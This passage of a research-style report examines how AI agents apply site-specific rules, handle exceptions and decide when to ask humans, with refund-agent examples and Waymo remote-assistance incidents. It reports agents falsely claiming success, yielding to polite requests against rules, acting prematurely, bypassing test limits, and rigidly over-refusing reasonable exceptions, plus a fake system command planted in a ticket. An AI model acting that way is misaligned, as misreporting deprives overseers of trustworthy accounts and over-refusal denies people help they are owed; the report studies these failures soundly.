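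The original documents with a search index had the lowest pass rate, 13 points below the three best designs, which were within a point of each other. An index cuts documents into passages, so the agent may retrieve a refund rule without its exceptions, or a draft without the heading that marks it as a draft. Replacing the index with shell commands raised the pass rate by nine or ten points, with both notes and original documents. The linked notes also halved the cost of each ticket, so the savings covered the extra cost of writing them after about 80 tickets. Each design handled 1,866 tickets, so gaps of nine points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a point or two would not be meaningful.

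In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) advise including in an instruction file only what an agent would not find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions. They gave coding agents 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance, and increased the cost by up to 19%. The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But the researchers counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, which would not show the benefit of following some instructions, such as one to update the change log.

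The experiment by Dang and colleagues supports that advice. When they put each project's rules into a single file and told the agents to read it, compliance with rules about commits, the labelled steps in which programmers save their work, rose from around 60% to almost 90%. Compliance with rules about programming style stayed near 85%, because the models already write in the usual style. A written rule helps most where the site's practice differs from what the model would do anyway, so the agent's instructions should include Birch's credit offer but probably not a reminder to be polite.

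An agent can also misapply a rule when turning it into code. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, had agents run purchasing for an invented company in the business software Odoo. One policy was to order only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent wrote code that accepted any vendor with a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in its name. That code would accept a Canadian supplier called Northern Timber and reject a Texan one called Smith & Sons. The code ran without errors, and the study's agents almost always reported success, even when they had failed.

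The models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may take fewer such shortcuts. Guarding against them takes little work, though. Whoever writes the rule can name the field that decides it ("the vendor's country code is US") and add a test case that the obvious shortcut would get wrong.

### Keeping the rules up to date

After each round of policy changes, Devanathan and colleagues sorted the tickets by what had happened to the rules behind them. The table shows the percentage that passed at Skyway.

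| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Notes, shell commands | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Prompts and workflows | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Notes, search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents, shell commands | 56 | 52 | 45 |
| Original documents, search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Agents with the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones, while those with compiled material did 3 to 7 points worse (the table's figures are rounded). The likely reason is that the old playbook stays on file beside the new one, whereas a builder who rewrites a note replaces the old value. The advantage of compiled material looks smaller when changed rules are compared with unchanged ones. Agents with the original documents did 7 points worse on changed rules in both designs, and those with compiled material ranged from 2 points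 better to 5 points worse.

Builders also made mistakes during the update. At Redwood, Sonnet 5.5 filtered the files by modification date to find new material. It missed dozens of added pages, and its pass rate dropped sharply. Later, when the experimenters limited the length of each prompt, Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 tested their updated agents without the limit, and the agents failed in use because their prompts were too long. An operator who updates an agent should therefore retest it under live conditions, using both cases whose correct answer has changed and cases whose answer should have stayed the same.

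Outside the laboratory, updating seems to depend on a few people. In the 448 instruction files whose history Shanto and colleagues could follow, the typical file had one author and two recorded changes, and 40.4% had only one change. Some unedited files may still be up to date. However, almost half of the changes to instruction files for GitHub's Copilot came shortly after an agent's contribution had failed or needed heavy review, which suggests that many teams update the rules only after something goes wrong. Developers can also easily miss a second copy of a rule. In repositories with the two most common kinds of file, the files covered nearly the same topics but shared only about a quarter of their headings, which makes it harder for a developer who edits one to find the matching section in the other.

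### When the agent has the rule and still breaks it

In all three settings of *Context2Agent Bench*, agents already had the rule they needed in most of the checks they failed. In the two settings with few documents, agents usually failed by taking the wrong action even though they had both the rule and the customer's details. In the third setting, Skyway, missing rules, missing customer details and wrong actions each accounted for about a third of the failed checks. Even with every necessary rule in its files, a Skyway agent failed four tickets in ten.

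In some of these cases, the definition of "having" a rule is loose, since an agent with ten thousand documents on disk counts as having every rule in them, whether or not it opens the right file. On the other hand, the order in which the researchers assigned causes biases the results against the finding, because they count a check as a missing rule even if the agent also forgot to question the customer.

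The clearest examples involve customers who politely asked for money they were not entitled to. When they requested an exception ("Please skip the usual steps and just issue it"), about nine in ten agents paid, even with the rule against it in their files. By contrast, no agent paid when a Skyway ticket contained a fake system command to issue a $500 travel credit. The few agents that refused the polite requests mostly had a checklist of conditions to go through before paying. The builders had left the payment tools unguarded, and a check outside the agent could have blocked the payments.

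Agents also acted too soon. Some simulated customers gave a wrong booking, date or amount and corrected it in their next message. Agents passed 66% of tickets with a plain, cooperative customer, but less than half that share with these customers. They often failed because they had already made a payment or closed the conversation before the correction arrived.

Agents working on software also break rules they have been given. The agents tested by Dang and colleagues nearly always opened the file containing all of a project's rules, but they still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Some of these violations may be measurement errors, since human reviewers accepted only 87% of a sample of the automatic checks. The length of the list may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also break single requirements. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026)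 gave agents one extra requirement with each task, based on a real maintainer's review comment, and 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests broke it. The study deliberately used tasks in which a natural repair would break the requirement. When Yu and colleagues supplied the constraints relevant to each task, the violation rate fell by at most 6.4 percentage points and stayed above 30%. The small purchasing test described earlier, where supplying the rules removed most of the failures, seems to be one of the easier cases.

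Maintainers' own judgments are harder to interpret. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed a sample of human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and rejected 32% of them. After an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included bugs, damage to other code, and poor quality, a category that combined generally bad style with breaches of the project's standards. Local conventions therefore explain an unknown share of the rejections. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after a comment, and none was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

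These results only partly support the thesis that differences between sites cause agents to fail. The agents failed when a clause was deleted, which is very direct evidence that missing local knowledge causes failures. But many failures remain when the agents have that knowledge, and some of these have little to do with the site. An agent that pays before the customer has finished correcting a date would do so at Alder, Birch and Cedar alike. Agents need to know the local rule to follow it reliably, but knowing it isn't enough. This affects oversight too, because someone can supply a missing rule once, but an agent that ignores a rule it has needs checking for as long as it does so.

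The size of each share at a real company is uncertain. Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder, setting and design only once, so the ranking of individual builders could change if the runs were repeated. The one runtime model they used was older than some of the builders, and a stronger one might apply rules better and leave missing knowledge as the main problem. The customers were simulated, and each ticket in the two main settings was paired with only one type of customer, so a type that looks difficult may have been given harder tickets.

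### Making the sites alike instead

A company could also leave the agent as it is and change the sites. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had the same refund policy, the company would have only one set of rules to collect and test, and what the agent learned at Alder would apply at the other two. But a common policy would prevent only the failures that come from missing or mistaken local rules, so an agent that gives in to polite requests would still do so.

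Sharing one document also changes how updates fail. Suppose each update to a document has a 10% chance of being wrong. If three sites have separate documents and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one site has a wrong rule after a change is 27% (1 − 0.9³). If the sites share a document, the chance is 10%, but any error affects all three. The expected number of wrong sites is 0.3 in both cases, but with a shared document the company can check the rules for all three sites at once.

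Projects lose little by removing a difference that has no purpose. Dawarich could probably settle on one formatting program without losing anything. Django requires an issue number in its commit messages and Flask, another web framework, forbids one, but perhaps either project could accept the other's rule. There would be many differences to remove, though. Dang and colleagues found a similar rule in another project for only 12 of their 823 rules, although they compared wording and would have missed rules that say the same thing in different words.

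Other differences exist for a reason. Skyway's agents needed handbooks for 202 airports and document rules for 60 destination countries, and an airline can't standardise what airports and governments decide. Django objects to distinct() because its users run different databases, and a project that supports only one might not need that rule. Without its telephone call, Cedar might lose its largest customer. People who want to simplify the rules often can't see the reason for them, just as distinct() looked like a good fix to anyone who hadn't tested it with PostgreSQL. Before abolishing a local rule, the company should ask the people who apply it what would happen without it. If nobody knows, dropping the rule at one site for a limited time is safer than dropping it everywhere.

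The company can also standardise the form of the rules and let their content differ. Shanto and colleagues propose a template for instruction files with 16 standard headings. When a language model wrote files with the template, they covered 82.8% of the expected topics, compared with 18.7% without it. But in a hand check of 278 sections written by a model that could consult similar examples, only 19.4% fully preserved what the developers had meant. A standard form is good at showing that something is missing, and people at the site still have to supply the content. For the three subsidiaries it might look like this:

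| Question | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much may the agent refund on its own? | $500 | No rule found | No rule found |
| What must it offer first? | Nothing | Credit | Nothing |
| What happens before it refuses a large customer? | No rule found | No rule found | Staff telephone |
| Who decides when the rules give no answer? | Supervisor | Finance manager | Account manager |

Each "no rule found" entry should go to the person named in the bottom row, preferably before the agent meets a case that depends on their answer.

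## Deciding what the agent does when a rule does not fit the case

Even at a site with a complete list of rules, the agent will meet requests that the rules fit badly. It can follow the rule as written, depart from it, ask a person, or decline, which means doing nothing and telling the customer so. The best choice depends on why the rule doesn't fit. The refund agent might receive these five requests:

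- *A written exception applies.* Birch requires an offer of credit first, except for goods under a safety recall, where the customer gets money at once. A customer returns a recalled heater.
- *The wording defeats the purpose.* Alder takes back clothes only in their original condition. A customer returns a shirt that was already torn when it arrived.
- *The rules give no answer.* A customer of Cedar wants money back for an unused gift card, which no document mentions.
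- *Two rules conflict.* Head office forbids offering credit for faulty goods, but Birch's own rule requires the offer for every refund. A customer returns a faulty kettle.
- *Someone without authority asks for an exception.* A customer of Alder has missed the deadline for returns and asks the agent to overlook it just this once.

| Request | Follow the rule | Depart from it | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
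| Recalled heater | Right, since the exception is part of the rule | Breaks a clear instruction | Takes up someone's time for an answer already in writing | Withholds money the customer is due |
| Torn shirt | Makes the customer pay for the company's mistake | Right, if the agent has understood the purpose | Right, but slower | Same as following |
| Gift card | Impossible | The agent makes up a policy | Right | Refuses something the company might allow |
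| Faulty kettle | Obeying either rule breaks the other | Same as following, since departing from one rule means obeying the other | Right, unless the company has ranked its rules | Withholds money the customer is due |
| Missed deadline | Right | Pays anyone who asks nicely | Takes up a supervisor's time for an answer already in writing | Same as following |

The agent's main difficulty with the heater is noticing that the exception exists. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested whether it helps to make a model quote the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. None of the five models improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the cases that quoting was meant to help. These were older open models, and a stronger one might benefit. A tool that checks whether a product is on the recall list would be more dependable than having either kind of model quote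 the clause.

Courts have long had ways to deal with conflicting rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two: a hierarchy of laws, in which American federal law overrides conflicting state law, and precedent, which binds courts to earlier rulings. A company can copy both by stating that head office's rules override Birch's and by keeping a list of decided cases. The agent could then settle the kettle request without asking anyone.

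A customer can't authorize an exception but can supply facts. A photograph of the torn shirt may change what the agent should do, but a plea to overlook the deadline should not. If the customer says that a supervisor has agreed, the agent should check with the supervisor or in a record that customers cannot edit. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models in nine scenes and found that newer ones hold their position more often when a user pushes. But most of the support agents in the previous section still gave in to polite requests, so an operator shouldn't rely on a newer model to refuse.

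The torn shirt is the hardest of the five, because a sensible agent could reach a good answer by ignoring what the rule says.

### Rules and discretion

Legal theorists have argued for decades about what a decision-maker should do when a rule does not fit the case. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) starts by observing that every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is both too broad, because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and too narrow, because it does not mention bears or pigs.

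For Schauer, a rule has force only if people follow it even where it fits badly. A waiter who admits every animal that won't disturb the diners is deciding case by case and treating the sign as a rule of thumb. One position in between is for the waiter to decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one of them.

The strongest reason for keeping to a badly fitting rule is that rules settle who decides. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving over 55 miles an hour only has to establish the car's speed, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) develops this view of rules as a way to allocate power. Alder's $500 refund ceiling works the same way. An agent that refunds $505 because the extra five dollars is trivial may be right about the five dollars, but it has made a decision that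 the company gave to a supervisor.

Schauer also says that narrowing a rule to admit the guide dog seems to claim less authority than widening it to exclude the pig, but that this depends on which mistakes one fears more. For a refund agent, the worse mistake is usually an improper payment. Suppose a customer splits a $900 claim into two requests for $450, each under Alder's ceiling. The wording allows the agent to pay both, but the purpose of the ceiling suggests that a supervisor should see them. If the agent refers them, the worst outcome is a few wasted minutes. An operator can therefore let the agent depart from the wording to be more careful but require it to ask before it pays something the wording forbids.

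*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, whereas a standard, such as "give refunds where reasonable", leaves someone to judge afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone applies them, so rules make sense for situations that come up often. If writing a rule about gift cards takes $300 of the finance manager's time, and deciding a single request without it takes $6, the rule pays for itself after 50 requests.

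Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A rule with twenty exceptions is still a rule if the company wrote them all in advance. The torn shirt is therefore an argument against Alder's very short rule about clothes, but perhaps only a weak argument for giving the agent discretion.

Rules are also easier to audit. A program can list every refund over $500 that no supervisor approved, but somebody has to read the conversation to judge whether a refund was reasonable. An operator who lets the agent use its judgment takes on that extra work, but gets decisions that suit the case if the agent's judgment is good.

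### How models and people treat exceptions

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) was an early test of whether language models could predict when people would excuse breaking a moral rule. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) had models decide for themselves whether to make an exception. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy, a request that broke it, and a yes-or-no question. One is the torn shirt. In others, a pizza chain delivers only within ten miles, a bank requires a credit score of 580, and a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10.

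Each scenario came in six versions, most of which differed in how badly the request broke the policy. The flour, for example, cost between $10.01 and $25. The researchers asked 303 people in the United States to judge all ten scenarios, each in one randomly chosen version, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations.

People's answers depended on the size of the breach. When a customer lived 15 miles outside the pizza chain's delivery area, 90.6% refused to deliver, but 59.6% agreed when the customer lived only a hundredth of a mile outside it. Most also accepted the torn shirt (72.7%) and bought the flour when it cost a cent too much (92.3%).

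The 13 models refused nearly everything, and the size of the breach made little difference. For each developer, the table shows the number of combinations, out of 60, in which people refused significantly less often than the developer's models did.

| Developer | Models | Combinations where people refused less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 | 58 |
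| Meta | Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 55 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash Lite | 48 |

Gemini models were the most flexible, but the counts are not strictly comparable because the researchers queried GPT-4o 1,000 times per combination and Claude Sonnet 4 five times. A difference of the same size is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample.

#### Attempts to make the models more flexible

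Telling a model to reason within an ethical framework barely helped. The researchers tried consequentialism (judging an act by its results), deontology (by duties), and virtue ethics (by the character it expresses). GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three. Its reason under consequentialism was that the friend might be upset, and under virtue ethics that the extra cent would be a small breach of integrity.

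Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, did slightly better. For GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's over all the combinations from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, had a much larger effect. One version used only people's yes or no answers (labels). Another also included their explanations, making a typical example about 18 words long. The table shows the average gap between the models and people, in percentage points.

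| Model | No fine-tuning | Labels | Explanations | Explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that training on explanations was critical, but only the GPT-4o results support this. Gemini's decisions were closer to people's when it was trained on labels alone. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, covering four scenarios for labels and five for explanations, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training files as possible violations of its usage policies. Still, GPT-4o did better with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 labels. A company with thousands of old refund decisions and no recorded reasons could reasonably try labels first.

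The last column shows how each model answered the other nine scenarios after training on just one, such as the flour. Both models were still much closer to people than they had been before training. To check that the models had not simply learned to say yes more often, the researchers shuffled the six versions and compared the models' refusal rates with people's again. The match was far better in the true order, so the models had learned to take account of how serious a breach was. But all ten scenarios have the same form, with one policy, one breach and one answer, so transfer from flour to pizza is weak evidence of how an agent trained at Alder would handle a long conversation with a customer of Birch.

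*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that fine-tuning can succeed where prompts fail because a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words, and the most important judgments are often the hardest to express.

#### What the comparison with people leaves out

The benchmark is what ordinary Americans say they would do, which may differ from what a company wants. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely. A participant who accepts the torn shirt also doesn't have to explain the refund to a manager.

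The scenarios also did not include the option of asking before deciding. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it recommended telling the friend about the price. That is arguably the best answer for anyone who can call the friend, but the study counted it as a refusal. Some of the measured rigidity may therefore reflect reasonable attempts to check first.

An agent that applies rules rigidly in written test cases may still give way to customers. The support agents that paid polite customers against the rules ran on a newer model and took part in full conversations, and either could explain why they were less rigid. An operator who fine-tunes an agent to grant more exceptions should test whether customers can also persuade it more easily.

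### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. The newest models in the April 2026 version of the paper are Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The nearest newer evidence comes from law. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and a court put the damages at $750,000. Nebraska law allows the full amount, while Kansas law caps it at $250,000. The task was to decide which state's law applied. The judges chose correctly 52% of the time, while GPT-5 chose correctly in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also chose correctly every time.

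The judges' departures were partly systematic. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, perhaps because they thought the cap unjust to a badly injured woman. Posner and Saran leave open whether such departures are errors. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal without regard to how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students did the same, but sympathy influenced experienced judges.

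These results suggest that models kept following rules strictly until at least late 2025. They don't show what a model would do when a rule is one cent away from fitting, because the legal case had no such version.

### Prompting the agent to separate a rule from its intent

Fine-tuning takes data and money, so Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect with a prompt. It takes the model through four steps:

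1. State the user's underlying goal and the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which protects safety, security, law or ethics, or as a soft guideline, such as a preference or a budget.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
4. Decide and give the reasons.

Khan tested the prompt with GPT-4o on 20 scenarios and scored the answers against decisions he had fixed in advance. The model matched 19 of them with the prompt, 16 without it, and 15 when told only to think step by step.

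The gain over the plain question comes from three scenarios, few enough to be chance. In one, the model bought a laptop for $1.50 over a $1,500 budget, but the prompt lists budgets as an example of a soft guideline, which almost gives the answer away. In the other two, one user forbade external software libraries and another wanted a story strictly under 500 words. The prompted model recommended a library and planned a story of about 600 words. Khan scored both as correct, though many users would disagree. In the one scenario the prompted model failed, it refused to switch off a smoke detector, and Khan thinks that refusal was better than the answer he had set as correct.

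For someone setting permissions, the main problem is how budgets are classified. The same prompt might lead the agent to treat Alder's $500 ceiling as a soft guideline and pay $505. A company can avoid this by labelling its own rules as hard or soft. The prompt also has no step for asking a person, which would be easy to add.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that models cannot reliably judge people's intent on their own and should help people express it. Under this approach, the agent that receives the torn shirt would draft an exception, such as "accept damaged clothes if the damage happened before delivery", and a supervisor at Alder would approve or edit it, deciding the policy without having to write it from scratch.

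### When to act and when to ask

An agent that asked about every doubtful case would take up too much of people's time. Let p be the chance that acting is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts, the expected loss is p times L. It should therefore ask when

p × L > c

Suppose the company cannot recover a $400 refund paid by mistake, and referring the case to a person costs $6 (nine minutes at $40 an hour). If the refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $8, so the agent should ask. At 1%, the expected loss is $4, so the agent should pay. The two costs are equal at 6/400, or 1.5%.

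Declining also has a price, because a customer who was entitled to the refund may leave. If a wrong refusal costs $50, the expected costs are:

| Chance that paying is wrong | Pay | Decline | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $49.50 | $6 | Pay |
| 2% | $8 | $49 | $6 | Ask |
| 50% | $200 | $25 | $6 | Ask |
| 90% | $360 | $5 | $6 | Decline |

Asking has the lowest expected loss for any p between 1.5% and 88%. The calculation overstates the benefit of asking because it assumes that the person always answers correctly.

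#### Poorly calibrated estimates

An agent is well calibrated if it is wrong in 1% of the cases where it puts its chance of being wrong at 1%. If it reports 1% but is wrong 5% of the time, it pays at an expected loss of $20 when asking would have cost $6.

Small samples don't reveal such errors reliably. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time will make no mistakes in 100 cases about 13% of the time, so 100 cases without a mistake don't prove that its error rate is below the 1.5% threshold. The agent's own confidence is a doubtful guide too. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models decided hypothetical legal disputes, and some gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases. Those models are old now, but an operator can still easily check for inconsistency by running a case several times and referring it if the answers differ.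 Consistent answers can still be wrong, so past cases that people have checked are a better source for p.

#### Irreversible acts

L depends on whether the company can undo the action. If staff can recover a mistaken refund with $30 of work, L is $30, and the agent should ask only when p exceeds 20%. If the agent might delete records whose loss would cost $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. No agent can estimate p that precisely, so the operator should require a person's approval for that kind of action, whatever the agent's estimate.

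Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In one of Khan's scenarios, a company sends urgent announcements only by official email, but the email server is down and someone must warn staff immediately about a security flaw. The harm from delay belongs in c, and here it could be far larger than the price of somebody's time. The operator should decide in advance what the agent may do in such emergencies.

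#### The same error in many cases

The formula treats each case separately, but an agent that misreads a rule will misread it every time. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that people may apply a bad rule inconsistently, while an AI system will apply it a million times.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misunderstood whether Cedar refunds gift cards, and that each wrong refund again costs $400. For a single request, the expected loss is $4, less than the $6 cost of asking. If 1,000 customers make the same request, there is a 1% chance of losing $400,000, so the expected loss is $4,000, and one question would settle every case. When n cases depend on the same reading of a rule, the agent should ask once if p × n × L exceeds c. With these figures, two cases are enough to justify asking.

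The agent can apply the answer to later cases only if it records the reason for the answer and the limits on it. For example, it can apply "Refund any unused gift card bought in the past year" to every customer of Cedar, but it should not apply "Refund this one, because she is our largest account" to other customers.

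## Estimating how much human oversight a site will need

Before switching the agent on at a site, the operator needs to know how many people to have ready to answer its questions. The operator can make a first estimate from just the number of tasks per hour, the share the agent refers to a person, and the minutes a person spends on each referral.

### From tasks to reviewers

Suppose the refund agent handles 400 tasks an hour at Birch and refers 3% of them, which makes 12 referrals. At four minutes each, they take 48 minutes of work, or 0.8 of a reviewer:

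reviewers needed = tasks per hour × share referred × minutes per referral ÷ 60

One reviewer could keep up on average, but customers would still wait because referrals arrive at irregular intervals, averaging five minutes. In the standard queueing model, cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Under that model, a lone reviewer who is busy 80% of the time gets to each case after 16 minutes on average. With two reviewers, the average wait falls below a minute.

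Oversight demand also includes checking finished work and correcting mistakes. Suppose people at Birch check 5% of the 388 tasks the agent completes alone, at two minutes each, and 1% of those 388 go wrong and take ten minutes each to correct. Checking and correcting each add about 39 minutes, bringing the total to 126 minutes an hour, or 2.1 reviewers. Referring fewer cases doesn't necessarily save much time. If the agent decided all 12 doubtful cases itself and got four wrong, Birch would save 48 minutes on referrals but spend 40 more on corrections.

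The share of tasks the agent refers to reviewers is the hardest number to know in advance. If the agent refers six cases in a pilot of 200 tasks, the measured share is 3%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. Birch would then need between 0.4 and 1.7 reviewers for referrals alone. Figures from other companies depend on those companies' tasks and settings. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that in a mode where an automated check screens some of the agent's actions, about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. At that rate, Birch would need 1.9 reviewers for referrals.

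Self-driving taxis are a useful comparison because they work alone at many sites and refer doubtful cases to people, though they don't run on the kind of agent this report mostly describes. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say.

Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on how much time its remote assistants can spend on each ride. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 2,400 rides an hour, so assistants working without pause could spend at most 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. This limit excludes other support staff, such as the crews who collect stranded cars.

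### When the whole site becomes an exception

Now suppose a courier strike delays every parcel at Birch, and customers ask for refunds that no rule covers. The share referred rises from 3% to 30%.

| | Ordinary hour | During the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 | 400 |
| Referrals | 12 | 120 |
| Referrals that two reviewers can clear | 30 | 30 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 90 |
| Reviewers needed to keep up | 0.8 | 8 |

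After three hours, 270 cases are waiting, and a customer who joins the queue will wait nine hours. Once the strike ends and referrals return to 12 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 18 cases an hour, so they need another 15 hours to clear it.

Exceptions at one site often arrive together because they share a cause. If referrals at Birch were independent, only about three hours in every thousand would have more than 22, so a count above 22 within an hour makes a good alarm. During the strike, this alarm would go off within 12 minutes, with fewer than 20 cases waiting.

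Keeping eight reviewers at Birch permanently would be wasteful, since they would be busy only a tenth of the time on ordinary days. Sharing reviewers between sites helps if only one site has an exception. Six people covering all three subsidiaries can clear 90 referrals an hour. If Alder and Cedar send 12 each an hour while Birch sends 120, the backlog grows by 54 an hour, compared with 90 when Birch has only its own two reviewers. But each of the six then has to know three sets of rules.

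As with the gift cards at Cedar, asking once takes much less human time than asking about each case. The finance manager can set a rule ("until the strike ends, refund any parcel more than five days late") and let the agent apply it. Until the manager decides, the agent needs a harmless way to handle the waiting cases. Waiting overnight is usually fine for a refund request but not for a car in the middle of an intersection.

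### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

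Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a January filing with the state's utilities regulator. It reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. The calculation predicts this delay before any visible trouble, since a queue grows steadily only when requests arrive faster than the staff can clear them.

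Waymo counted 1,593 stops in which a car stood for two minutes or more and needed outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but someone had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

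At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote assistants to cars. If staffing in December was similar to February's, there was about one assistant on duty worldwide for every 12 of those 829 cars, and cars in other cities needed help too.

The delays may also have added to the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some stalled cars were blocking others. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. The calculation for Birch leaves out these effects, although a customer who hears nothing for three hours may well write again and add to the queue.

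Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo did so within an hour of the surge in requests, but an alarm based on the number of requests might have let it act sooner.

Waymo has since added such an alarm. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. The company says that in a regionwide outage it can now instruct the cars directly, so they don't have to ask (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is the same remedy as the finance manager's single decision at Birch.

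California also tightened its rules in April 2026. Autonomous vehicle companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, as Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A smaller fleet sends staff fewer requests, so limiting its size can keep demand within what they can handle.

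### A wrong answer in Austin

Having enough reviewers doesn't help if they give wrong answers. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes such a case in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

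An earlier series of illegal passes was a different failure, which Waymo traced to its software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses. After an update in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly detect that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and had corrected the software in every car by November 17, eight weeks before the assistant's mistake.

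Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the correction. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a case in Austin on March 25. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, and said most of the incidents had happened after it. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had documented six.

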